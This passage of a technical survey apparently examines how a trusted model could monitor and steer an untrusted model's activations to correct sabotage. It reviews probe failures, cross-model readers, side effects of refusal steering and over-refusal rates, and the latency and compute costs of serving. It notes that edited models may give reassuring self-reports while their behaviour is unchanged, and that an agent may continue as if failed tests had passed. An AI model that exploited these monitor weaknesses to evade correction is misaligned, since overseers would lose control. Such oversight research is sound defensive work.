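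A reader can also be applied to the difference between the two versions' activations for the same prompt, which removes much of what they have in common. Karvonen and colleagues used such differences to identify the subject of harmful fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, from harmless prompts. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used them to recover most of the secret words in a similar set of models. A reader from a trusted earlier version is probably an overseer's best option, but it depends on the problem having started after that version. It has also mainly worked when the changes between versions were fairly small, as with the honesty direction that survived fine-tuning.

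A reader from a different model family does much worse. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to describe directions inside Llama 3.1 8B. They added a learned conversion for models whose activations differ in size from Llama's. The table shows how well the descriptions predicted where each vector would be active, as a correlation multiplied by 100. The readers were trained only on single features, so their training data included neither kind of vector in the table.

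| Reader of Llama 3.1 8B | Full activations | Differences between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, conversion starts out random | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, conversion aligned beforehand | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Look up the most similar training example | 38.9 | 18.5 |

The previous version of Llama read the target's activations as well as the target itself did, which again favors using an earlier version as the second model. Qwen did worse than looking up the most similar example. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama did poorly until the researchers trained the conversion to match the two models' activations, and it still did much worse than the target after that.

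*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model's advantage in reading itself comes from its architecture, because it already works in its own coordinates. If so, a good enough translation between the two models' coordinates could make an unrelated trusted model usable.

The advantage was smaller when Li and colleagues trained readers to predict whether and how an edit would change a model's answer. They made the edits by replacing activations in Qwen3-8B while it completed factual sentences. Qwen was exactly right about itself 64.0 percent of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B was right about Qwen 54.1 percent of the time. A trusted model with this skill could discard some bad edits before trying them.

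Safety researchers most want a weaker trusted model to read a stronger untrusted one, and *VERS* tests this setup. The study fitted linear maps between the activations of Qwen3-1.7B and those of larger Qwen models, then applied the small model's autoencoder to the larger models' activations. The variance explained fell from 0.63 on the small model to 0.33 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.39 on a 30-billion-parameter one. Most of the loss came from converting activations to text and back, since the maps alone explained 0.58 and 0.69.

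The information that survived mostly described the text the larger model had read. The study looked at points where the two models differed in how likely they were to start doubting, and checked whether the descriptions of their activations differed in the same way. The correlations were between 0.07 and 0.19. A trusted model can read the text itself, so a reader like this adds very little.

The small model was much better at supplying an edit. *VERS* used edited descriptions of a single solution to build a direction that made the small model check its work less. The same direction, mapped into larger models with up to 235 billion parameters, shortened their answers to a set of mathematics problems by 30 to 35 percent. Random directions mapped the same way made the answers longer. The edit's strength had to be tuned for each model, and all the models came from one family. Both the small and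 large models check their work, but if a larger model represents a plan that the smaller one could never have formed, the smaller one may have no matching direction to supply.

HyperSteer is another hint that the network writing the edit need not share the target's weights. When Sun and colleagues started this network from random weights instead of a copy of the target's, its score on unseen instructions in a small test fell only from 0.623 to 0.582, though its score on instructions it had seen fell further, from 0.733 to 0.601. Starting from random weights would prevent the network from directly inheriting a hidden goal, but it would still learn from the target's activations and outputs.

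A weaker trusted model might therefore do better working only with text, while a reader built from an earlier version of the target describes the activations. There is a little evidence that it could do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether claims in the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations matched the original text, and found it generally reliable, with some mistakes. Claims about what the larger model is planning are harder to check, because the smaller model has no original text to compare them with.

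## What an edit changes, intended and unintended

An edit has to change the behaviour that prompted it and leave the rest of the model's work unchanged. Many edits fail to do one or the other, even when they follow a direction in activation space that predicts the behaviour well.

### When a direction predicts but does not cause

Training a probe produces a direction that correlates with a behaviour in the training examples but may not cause it. Suppose the first number in a three-number activation records how unsure a model is, and later layers use only that number to determine whether the answer hedges. Without edits, the second number always equals the first, so a probe that reads only the second predicts hedging perfectly. If an editor changes the activation from (3, 3, 1) to (3, 0, 1), the probe's score falls from 3 to 0, but the model hedges as much as before.

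Nothing in the probe's training separates the two numbers. If the second were slightly less noisy, training would even favour it.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found signals like this in practice. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, and ranked the features separately by how much a probe relied on them and by how strongly the model's output responded to them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of random features. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's score but not the model's behaviour.

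This is a problem for any system that checks an edit by running the same probe again. The score would drop, and the system would wrongly record a success. Checking the output probabilities or the text avoids this problem.

Developers can avoid some inert directions beforehand. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found directions along which a change has a large effect on the later layers, then trained probes restricted to those directions. These probes were nearly as good as ordinary ones at detection and much better at steering, where they often did about as well as a difference in means. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well a concept could be read from the activations at each layer using the model's own output stage. Across five models, this measure correlated with the strength of the steering effect at between 0.86 and 0.91. Steering had no effect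 when a concept was present but could not be read this way.

### Seven models and no corrected answers

The clearest failure was in correcting factual mistakes. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. For each model, they trained probes to predict from the activations whether an answer would be wrong. At the layer where the probe worked best, they computed the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers. They then added this difference to the residual stream at the last token before the answer, using three positive and three negative strengths.

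None of the edits turned a wrong answer into a right one. Editing the final layer instead gave the same result, as did sampling answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token.

The accuracy figures imply that the models gave about 2,400 wrong answers in total, which makes more than 14,000 attempts at correction. It is suspicious that none succeeded, because even a useless edit should occasionally lead a model to the right answer by chance, especially when the model samples at random. The paper doesn't report how often the edits changed the answer at all, so the edits may have had very little effect. Roy and colleagues say they can't tell whether the direction is inert or their edits were badly calibrated.

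The models were also small, and each edit changed one token at one layer. The probes were weak, with a best AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73, so the directions may have been poor estimates. Most importantly, no edit can make a model produce a fact it never learned, and the smallest model answered only 13.2 percent of the questions correctly. A good edit might have made it answer "I don't know", but the scoring counted only correct answers as successes.

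Better-controlled experiments have also had trouble turning a signal about correctness into correct answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. It first confirmed that the edits worked mechanically. An edit of zero strength changed nothing, and stronger edits had larger effects, which lasted about 32 tokens. It then tried seven ways of choosing a direction, including three that involved further training. The answers changed, but none of the methods consistently made more of them correct. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), the best of four methods produced no net gain at its standard strength and corrected fewer than a quarter of the missed errors at high strength.

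An edit can also fail because it disturbs other computation that uses the same direction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined mistakes by models answering medical questions. Erasing the direction that predicted failure lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the model was using it. But an estimated 88 percent of the signal was shared with computation the task needed, and pushing along the direction disturbed that computation too. The probe's confidence about a case was also unrelated to how much steering helped (the correlation was −0.002), so an overseer can't assume that edits will work best where its probe is most confident.

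### Why refusal and honesty are easier to steer

Edits for refusal, honesty and needless questions worked much better, as the earlier examples showed. In those cases the model could already behave either way, and the edit only had to make one behavior more likely, not supply a missing fact.

The successful experiments also used better edits. The trivia experiment, for example, differs from the honesty experiments in training data, choice of layer and number of tokens edited, so comparing them can't show which difference was decisive.

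GPT-6 Astra's successful edit to improve a small Qwen model's mathematics suggests that the kind of mistake an edit targets matters a lot. ZhiW explains that Astra found the Qwen model often got stuck repeating itself, so Astra built a direction from short artificial texts with and without repetition, rather than looking for one that separated right answers from wrong ones. This direction worked substantially better than one built from the model's real solutions.

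A trusted model, too, should probably target the specific habit behind a failure. Sabotage looks like a better target for this than ignorance, because a model that sabotages code could usually have written it properly.

An edit that clearly changes what a model says about itself may not change how it acts. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same edits to four models while they answered questionnaires about risk and while they did risk-taking tasks. Largely separate directions controlled the questionnaire answers and the behaviour. An overseer that asks an edited model whether it will now be careful could therefore get a reassuring answer even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

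### Does the model compute from the edited value?

An edit can produce the right next word without changing the information the model goes on to use. This matters when an agent is in the middle of a long task, because an edit might make it write that its tests failed while it continues as though they had passed.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) uses a puzzle to tell these cases apart. The model reads a list of moves and tracks a state with two parts, a simple tally that doesn't depend on the order of the moves and a single bit that does. Each move either flips the bit or keeps it, according to a fixed rule. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the whole state after every move.

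They then edited the activation at a token where the model had written the bit, so that the activation represented the opposite value while the written token stayed the same. Suppose the written bit is 0 and the next move flips it. Without the edit, the model writes 1. If the edit changes the internal value to 1 and the model computes from that value, it writes 0.

An edit that only pushed the model towards writing 0 would produce the same result, so the researchers also swapped the next move. If the new move keeps the bit, a model that computes from the edited value should now write 1. The model's answers mostly changed in this way.

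The next step followed the edited value 80 percent of the time under one version of the rule and 91 percent under the other, compared with about 2 percent for edits of the same kind in random directions. In a second model, Mistral 7B, it did so 93 and 94 percent of the time. When Qwen wrote the earlier states itself, its final answer followed the edit in 72 and 85 percent of the runs where it had made no mistakes before the edit. Those runs made up 46 and 77 percent of the total.

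Editing the bit changed the next step as intended only in the model trained on the intermediate states. The researchers repeated the test on the original Qwen model and on a version trained with the same moves and final answers but without the states in between. A classifier could read the bit perfectly in all three models, because the bit was written at that token. But in the two comparison models, the next step matched the edited value no more often than chance, so a classifier's ability to read the bit did not show that the model used it.

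Even in the trained model, an edit along the single strongest direction in the data failed in one version of the puzzle. The edit worked once the researchers added a second direction.

The researchers next tested an ordinary steering method by having Qwen put verbs into the past tense and Llama translate English into Spanish. The method averages the output of selected attention heads over prompts containing ten examples of the task. They added the resulting vector to prompts with scrambled examples, which no longer demonstrated the task, and measured how far the model moved towards the right answer.

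The steering vectors worked, but in Qwen they were 77 times as long as the natural difference between the activations for proper and scrambled prompts, and in Llama they were 26 times as long. Scaled down to the length of that difference, they had less than 2 percent of the effect of copying in the proper activations at every remaining layer. Copying in the proper activation at only one layer also had almost no effect. In Qwen, a steering vector for a different task worked at least as well as the correct one, but in Llama only the correct one worked.

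So the vectors changed the answer without recreating the state in which the model would normally give it. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. They therefore can't say how common this is, and they can't rule out that the natural state is spread over several layers or tokens.

After an edit, a trusted model could run a rough version of the study's test by checking whether the agent's next actions follow from the corrected information and change appropriately when the situation changes. Models that write out their reasoning have been trained extensively to compute from intermediate steps, so some of those steps may be editable, as the puzzle's steps were. This is speculation, because the study fine-tuned its models on this one puzzle.

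### Predicting the effect of an untested edit

A developer can't try every edit in every situation, so most plans for steering assume that a stronger edit produces more of the same effect and that two edits together produce both effects. Hewitt attributes these ideas to Chris Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, and built a counterexample to each. The first is a vector that makes the model do a different task at each of four strengths, and the second is a pair of vectors whose sum has an effect unrelated to that of either vector alone.

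Without these assumptions, a test covers little more than the setting the developer tested. If a trusted model can choose from ten prepared edits at five strengths, there are 50 settings to test. Allowing it to apply two edits at once adds 1,125 combinations. A method like DSAS, which scales the edit separately for each token, can apply any strength up to the maximum, and a test at full strength would not reveal a strange effect at half strength.

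One objection is that a vector made by subtracting averages might be much more orderly, because nobody optimised it to misbehave. Hewitt replies that an average of activations is itself an odd object, and that anyone who considers it more natural should define "natural". Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave in the simple way, at least in some contexts, but advises testing edits thoroughly rather than relying on the theory.

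Measurements of ordinary steering vectors are more encouraging. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models at five strengths each, using vectors made by subtracting averages. While the text stayed intact, the effects grew almost linearly with strength. For vectors of this kind, it therefore seems reasonable to estimate the effect of a moderate strength from tests at nearby strengths. Hewitt's examples are more worrying for edits produced by optimisation, such as those from the decoder's gradient or HyperSteer's network.

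### Needless refusals

A refusal vector added to every prompt blocks harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which makes refusal the clearest example of an effective edit doing damage. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several refusal directions and found that increasing the strength of any of them led to more refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. At moderate strengths, some directions separated the two kinds of prompt better than others, but at high strengths they all behaved almost identically.

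The amount of damage depends on the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) added refusal directions on prompts that models would otherwise accept. Refusals rose sharply in the Llama model, moderately in Qwen and only a little in Gemma. The study used separate directions for refusals based on missing knowledge and refusals based on safety, and its results suggest that the choice of direction affects the reason the model gives. A user with a harmless question could therefore get a refusal and a false explanation for it.

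Steering can also remove needless refusals. Some safety-trained models refuse to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room because of the word "kill". Cao, Yang and Zhao (2025), in *SCANS*, built a refusal vector $v$ as a difference in means between 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions. They applied it only in the middle layers, where the vector made words such as "cannot" and "reject" more likely. The system adds or subtracts it according to the request $q$:

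$$h \leftarrow h + \sigma(q)\,\alpha\, v$$

Here $\sigma(q)$ is +1 if the request seems harmful and −1 if it seems harmless. To decide which, the system adds an agreeable word such as "Sure" after the request and measures how the activation changes from the end of the request to the end of that word. It then compares this change with the average change for known harmful requests. If the similarity is below a threshold, the system treats the request as harmless and pushes the model away from refusing.

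The table shows how often four models refused requests from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous and unsafe ones that resemble them.

| Model | Safe requests refused, before | Safe requests refused, after | Unsafe requests refused, before | Unsafe requests refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.0% | 9.2% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 34.4% | 7.2% | 99.5% | 97.5% |
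| Vicuna 7B | 20.8% | 5.6% | 88.0% | 87.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.8% | 9.2% | 98.0% | 93.5% |

Needless refusals fell by 24.7 percentage points on average, and by 26.3 points on a second set of safe questions. General ability declined only slightly. For example, perplexity rose by no more than one point in the two larger models.

The loss of correct refusals is small but important. Since $\sigma$ is always +1 or −1, SCANS steers the model on every request. If it mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, it pushes the model towards complying. Llama 2 7B refused all 200 unsafe requests without SCANS, but failed to refuse 13 of them with it. The same mistake is safer with a conditional switch such as CAST, because it leaves the model's own refusal in place.

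Other methods try to leave activations from harmless requests almost unchanged. *AlphaSteer* (2025) replaces the fixed vector with a learned formula that computes an edit from the activation. It trains the formula to output almost no edit for activations from harmless prompts and a refusal vector for activations from harmful ones. For example, if the third number were 0 in every activation from a harmless prompt, as in (2, 1, 0) and (4, 3, 0), a formula that used only that number would leave them all unchanged. A harmless prompt unlike any in the training data could still produce an edit.

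*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model first towards refusing and then, as the answer continues, towards offering a constructive alternative, so a user whose harmless request triggers the edit by mistake still gets something useful.

### Fluency, ability and other behaviour

Refusals are easy to count, and for a long time researchers measured few other things that could go wrong. *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, argued that steering often made models significantly worse, and that many papers either didn't measure the damage or used tests that understated it. Since then, several benchmarks have measured some of this damage. *SteeringControl* (2025), for example, measures how steering one safety-related behaviour affects others.

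*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tested 23 methods on two Gemma models with 15 measures, including fluency, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Most tests tried to make the model express one of 500 concepts. Stronger steering generally had more side effects. Any activation-editing method that got the model to express the concept better than a prompt written by a language model also did more damage overall than the prompt.

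The next table gives some of the results for the smaller model, at the strength that gave each method its best overall score. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 2. The steering data were in English, and the other languages were Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A-PSR is a learned method that edits every layer and adjusts its strength for each token.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of fluency, other languages |
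|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

On unfamiliar prompts, most methods still produced the concept, but the answers became less fluent or less relevant. A developer who tested HyperSteer only in English would have missed almost two thirds of the fluency loss in the other languages. An overseer will also often have to make edits on unfamiliar material, since unusual situations are the most likely to need correction.

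These results don't settle whether prompting is the better safeguard, because most of the concepts were topics and styles, which a willing model can adopt when prompted. Weak edits sometimes improved abilities they weren't meant to affect, and reversing the direction of the edit removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The side effects therefore seem to come partly from real connections between concepts and partly from general disruption.

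An edit chosen to preserve some abilities can still damage others. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) selected layers and strengths that kept benchmark scores within a safety margin, then tested the same edits on abilities outside the protected set and found that some edits damaged them. The capped models' unchanged scores on four benchmarks are therefore good evidence that capping preserved those four skills, but weaker evidence that it preserved others.

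Ong and colleagues steered about 50 behaviours one at a time and measured the effect of each on a list of 67, such as explaining in depth and taking the initiative, using about 128,000 steered answers per model. Steering one behaviour had 22 to 33 reliable side effects on average, covering 33 to 50 percent of the list. A typical side effect shifted a behaviour's grade by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions shifted grades by only about 0.007, so the side effects came from the specific directions used and not simply from disturbing the model.

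Many of the side effects fit one pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse. Others depended on which trait was steered. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two steering vectors can't predict this difference, because it is the same whichever vector comes first. Similarity explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects, although a common shortcut is to assume that dissimilar vectors won't interfere. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also didn't predict its effect on refusals.

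The researchers therefore built a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. If $v_i$ is the steering vector for one behaviour and $r_j$ is a probe for another at a later layer, the predicted side effect is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

where $W$ is a matrix that estimates how a change at the edited layer will look by the time it reaches the probe's layer. Both $W$ and the probes come from fewer than 2,100 ordinary answers, without any steering. For the tenth of side effects that it predicted to be largest, the forecast correctly said whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction.

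A trusted model could run this calculation almost instantly and discard an edit that seems likely to weaken refusals. But the forecast is wrong between a fifth and a third of the time, so it is more useful for choosing what to test than as a replacement for testing. It also relies on a kind of probe that can pick up signals with no effect on the model's behavior.

### What a false alarm costs

A detector's false positive rate measures how often a system edits harmless work, but not what the edits do to it. If $F$ is the false positive rate and $c$ is the average damage an edit does to a flagged harmless task, the expected damage per harmless task is $F \times c$, so halving $c$ reduces it as much as halving $F$.

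Suppose an overseer monitors 100,000 tasks, of which 100 involve misconduct. Its detector catches 80 of those 100, and the edit fixes 40. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the overseer also edits 999 harmless tasks. If the edit ruins half of those, the system ruins about 500 harmless tasks to fix 40 bad ones. If the edit ruins 2 percent, the system ruins about 20. Many developers would reject the first system and accept the second, even though the detector is equally good in both.

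Herbster and colleagues report that in the honesty experiments, the fixed-target edit moved harmless tokens on Llama, which lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 16 percentage points. Reflection also classified the same region as dishonest, but its gentler edit lowered the score much less.

To estimate $c$, a developer needs harmless tasks that the detector flags. These tend to resemble harmful tasks, like the security questions in the Gemini tests, so an edit may hurt performance on them more than on average tasks. They are also scarce, since at a 1 percent false alarm rate, 1,000 harmless tasks yield only about ten. The developer could get a rough first estimate by applying the edit to every harmless test task, then refine it as real false alarms accumulate.

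Damage from an edit has to be measured differently for different tasks. An edit that makes a summary slightly stiff does little harm, while one that changes a single condition in a program may break it. Users notice a refusal and can complain, but they can't tell when an answer would have been better without an edit. Finding that kind of damage requires running the same flagged tasks with and without the edit and comparing the results.

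## Time and computing cost

An overseer adds time and computation to every task, including those where it makes no edits. The amount depends mostly on whether its work fits inside the calculation that the untrusted model already does for each token.

### One token through a server

Companies run language models on serving software that handles many requests at once. When a request arrives, the server processes the whole prompt in parallel, then generates the answer one token at a time. At each step, it takes the newest token from every active request, stacks these tokens into a batch and runs the batch through all the model's layers. This forward pass gives each request one new token.

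Suppose a model has 32 layers and a forward pass takes 20 milliseconds. The activation at layer 16 exists after about 10 milliseconds. A probe can score it immediately, and a prepared vector can change it before layer 17 starts. If the activation contains 4,096 numbers, scoring it takes 4,096 multiplications and editing it takes about as many. A model with 7 billion parameters needs billions of operations to process the same token. *On representation steering* puts the extra arithmetic for a slightly more complex edit at about 0.003 percent.

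A second language model can't finish in that gap, because it needs at least one full pass through its own layers for a one-word verdict and another for each further token. Unless the untrusted model pauses, it will have continued past that point before the second model finishes.

### When the verdict arrives late

If the untrusted model takes time $t$ per token and the verdict takes time $D$, the verdict arrives $D/t$ tokens late. At 20 milliseconds per token, a 600-millisecond verdict arrives 30 tokens late, enough for an agent to write a command that deletes a folder. A 150-token description of an activation, written at the same speed, arrives 150 tokens late, and the trusted model still has to read it and choose an edit.

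Faster hardware doesn't necessarily reduce the delay in tokens, because it can speed up the untrusted model too. In November, the vLLM team (2026), which develops a widely used open-source serving engine, reported running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 387 tokens per second for each user, or about 2.6 milliseconds per token. At that speed, a verdict that takes 600 milliseconds arrives about 230 tokens late. A description still arrives 150 tokens late if the reader speeds up as much as the untrusted model, and later if it speeds up less.

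While the trusted model runs a check, the system can pause generation, let the untrusted model continue and apply any edit late, or let it continue and go back to the flagged token if the check finds a problem. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens, the trusted model checks it after every 50, and only the second check finds a problem. If the system pauses, it waits for all ten checks, but if it goes back, it only has to regenerate tokens once.

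| Approach | Total time | Tokens written after the flagged point without the edit |
|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 10.0 s | – |
| Pause at every check | 16.0 s | 0 |
| Edit late | 10.0 s | 30 |
| Go back | 11.2 s | 0 (30 deleted and rewritten) |

Pausing adds 0.6 seconds at each of the ten checks. Going back adds 0.6 seconds to rewrite the 30 tokens and another 0.6 seconds to wait for the last check's result. If the trusted model checked every token, pausing would make the answer take 310 seconds.

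Going back is usually better than pausing, because a check that finds nothing adds almost no delay for the user. Going back only works if nobody has acted on the deleted tokens, so the server has to withhold the most recent 30 tokens from the user. The answer would start 0.6 seconds late and then appear at normal speed. The server also has to delay every tool call until it has been checked. An agent that makes many short tool calls would spend much of its time waiting, so going back would have little advantage over pausing.

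### What the model has already stored

A late edit also leaves results of the unedited computation in the model's key-value cache. At each layer, attention computes two vectors, a key and a value, from every token's activation. For a new token, it also computes a third vector, the query, and compares it with each earlier key. It then averages the earlier values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query more closely. The cache stores the keys and values so that the server doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

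Leaving out a normalisation step and the encoding of the token's position, the cache entries for token $p$ at layer $\ell$ are

$$k_{\ell,p} = W^K_\ell \, h_{\ell-1,p} \qquad v_{\ell,p} = W^V_\ell \, h_{\ell-1,p}$$

where the matrices $W$ are fixed weights and $h_{\ell-1,p}$ is the residual stream that enters the layer. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, showed that the cache holds no information beyond this. When they deleted it and recomputed everything, six small models produced exactly the same tokens as before.

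Suppose the system edits the output of layer 20 at token 100 in a 32-layer model. Token 100 gets new keys and values in layers 21 to 32, and those in layers 1 to 20 stay the same. Tokens 1 to 99 keep all their keys and values, because no token's activations depend on later tokens. Token 101 attends to the new keys and values, so its activations change from layer 21 upwards. If the edit also changes which token the model outputs as token 101, that token's activations change from layer 1.

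When an edit is late, the model computes the cache entries for the 30 tokens written in the meantime without it. If those tokens contain the start of a plan to sabotage a task, the model can still attend to that plan when generating every later token, and the edit has to counteract it. Going back to the flagged token and deleting the 30 tokens' entries removes the problem. Qasim and colleagues put Gemma 3 4B's cache at 136 kilobytes per token, so the deleted entries would total about 4 megabytes. The entries before the flagged token don't need to change.

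The system could also keep the existing text and recompute its cache entries with the edit switched on. This takes little time for short texts, because a server can process existing tokens in parallel. In timings by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B processed a 1,024-token prompt in 83 milliseconds, while writing that many tokens would have taken about 39 seconds. At the same rate, recomputing an agent's history of 100,000 tokens would take at least eight seconds. The model could also still follow the old text. Shih and colleagues' puzzle model mostly followed the edited value over the written token, but only after training on that puzzle.

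The cache can also be edited directly. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) added prepared vectors to the stored keys and values of one token, once, after the model had processed the prompt. They used this to make models reason step by step, and it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of science questions from 83.1 to 85.6 percent. An overseer that reaches its verdict late could use the same method to change a past token's stored keys and values without rerunning anything, though the researchers did not test it on misconduct.

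Servers often reuse the cache for a shared system prompt across many users. An editor that changes any entries in that cache has to make a private copy first, or the next user's answer will be computed from the edited entries.

### Why the software matters more than the arithmetic

Most steering experiments run on research code, which is easy to modify but slow. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared three ways of running Qwen3-8B on the same 256 mathematics problems and the same graphics processor (GPU). A standard research library produced 24 tokens per second when handling one request at a time and 654 when handling 32 together. The serving library vLLM produced 13,393. An overhead of a few percent on the research library is therefore weak evidence about the overhead on a server.

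Serving engines gain speed partly by recording the sequence of GPU operations for a forward pass and replaying it with a single command. *CoRun* (2026) explains that such a recording, called a CUDA graph, stays valid only while the operations and memory addresses stay the same. Code that stops after layer 16 to check whether an edit is needed breaks the recording. An editor can avoid this by keeping the edit in the recording permanently and changing only the numbers it uses. When no edit is needed, the system sets the edit's strength to 0 so that it adds nothing to the activations.

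Reading activations can break the recording too. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, tested an early version of vLLM Hook, a plug-in for accessing activations in vLLM. The plug-in made each token take five to eight times as long because it stopped at every layer to copy the activations to the computer's main memory. Their own system copies the activations to a separate area on the GPU and moves them out in the background. Exporting the activations from every layer this way raised Llama 3.1 8B's time per token from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds.

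Activations copied in the background reach the overseer after the model has moved on, so they can serve as input to a second language model but can't trigger an edit to the same token. A probe that triggers such an edit must run on the GPU as part of the forward pass.

The amount of data also matters. The developers of vLLM calculate that activations from four layers for 8,000 tokens take up 268 megabytes. When Yu and colleagues exported 325 different readings while the model processed prompts, processing took about seven to eight times as long. An overseer can avoid most of this by exporting only the data it needs. A probe only has to report a score, and a reader that describes one activation needs about 8 kilobytes.

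### Measured overheads

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, built steering into vLLM and timed it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They added all-zero vectors at every token, which affected the speed but not the answers. *vLLM-Lens*, another plug-in, reads and edits the residual stream in very large models, including one with a trillion parameters. The table shows how much longer models took to run with these and the other systems than without any reading or editing.

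| Study | What the system did at each token | Requests | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 7B model | Added a fixed vector | 64 at once | 2% |
| | Scaled the vector with a classifier | 64 at once | 4% |
| Xu and colleagues, 1.5B model | Added a vector at one layer | Many at once | 4% |
| | Added a vector at all 28 layers | Many at once | 7% |
| | Added three vectors at all 28 layers | Many at once | 10% |
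| | Added a vector at one layer | One | 16% |
| | Added a vector at all 28 layers | One | 19% |
| Belitsky and colleagues | Added a vector | One | about 50% |
| Yu and colleagues, 8B model | Copied out activations from every layer | Many, at low load | 4% |
| *vLLM-Lens*, 30B model | Copied out activations from one layer | Many at once | about 20% |

The same simple addition slowed the model by 2 percent in one study and about 50 percent in another, so the software must account for most of the difference. Similarly, in Xu and colleagues' tests of single requests, editing 28 layers took only slightly longer than editing one, which suggests that most of the slowdown came from having the editing code switched on at all.

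Some of the low percentage overheads would be higher on a fast server. In Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues' tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was barely faster than one with 7 billion, so something other than arithmetic was limiting both. For a single request, the classifier and the edit together added about 2.5 milliseconds to each token of the larger model, or 7 percent of the time it already took. The same delay would be over a third of the 7 milliseconds that Yu and colleagues measured for a model of similar size. However, they used a newer GPU, and a CUDA graph would probably remove much of the delay.

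Large models don't fit on one GPU, so servers often split each layer's weights across several. The GPUs then add up their partial results, which gives each one a complete copy of the residual stream. Only one GPU needs to read the activations, but every GPU has to apply the same edit to its copy.

Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, steered models with 4 to 70 billion parameters split across four GPUs. They edited activations during the normal forward pass and reused the key-value cache. They report no loss of speed but give no timing for the same models without steering, so the study doesn't show how much time or computation steering adds. They measured about 17 to 28 tokens per second in runs that recorded activations at every layer. A widely quoted 41-fold speedup is relative to an older tool that reran the model for each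 layer.

### Editing some requests in a shared batch

A safety editor would normally edit only a few of the requests in a batch. The serving engine tracks which tokens belong to each request, and *vLLM-Lens* uses this information to add a vector only to the tokens of the requests being edited. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign of the plug-in that was very slow in Yu and colleagues' test. The new version builds the edit into the CUDA graph and lets each request set its own vector, layers and strength.

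Neither project has published timings for batches in which the system edits only some requests. Ko and colleagues describe the overhead as small but give no figure. The results for fully edited batches are probably a reasonable guide, since editing fewer tokens shouldn't take more arithmetic.

All the requests in a batch wait for the same forward pass, so a slow edit to one user's answer delays everyone else's. In the worst case, one flagged request would prevent the whole batch from using the recorded sequence of GPU operations and make every answer several times slower. A developer could avoid this by moving flagged requests to a separate server, which could be small at a false positive rate of 1 percent but would have to copy or rebuild the requests' caches.

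### The cost of a written description

Describing activations in words takes far more time and computation than steering. The natural language autoencoder by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues writes about 500 tokens for each activation. At 20 milliseconds a token, one description takes 10 seconds. The verbaliser is as large as the target model, so each description needs roughly as much computation as 500 tokens of the target's answer. Describing one activation in every 500 would about double the computation needed for generation, and describing every activation would multiply it by about 500. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, which would require more than about 5 million tokens of description.

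The copy must also be trained before it can produce its first description. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. The copy then needs its own GPU memory for as long as the overseer runs.

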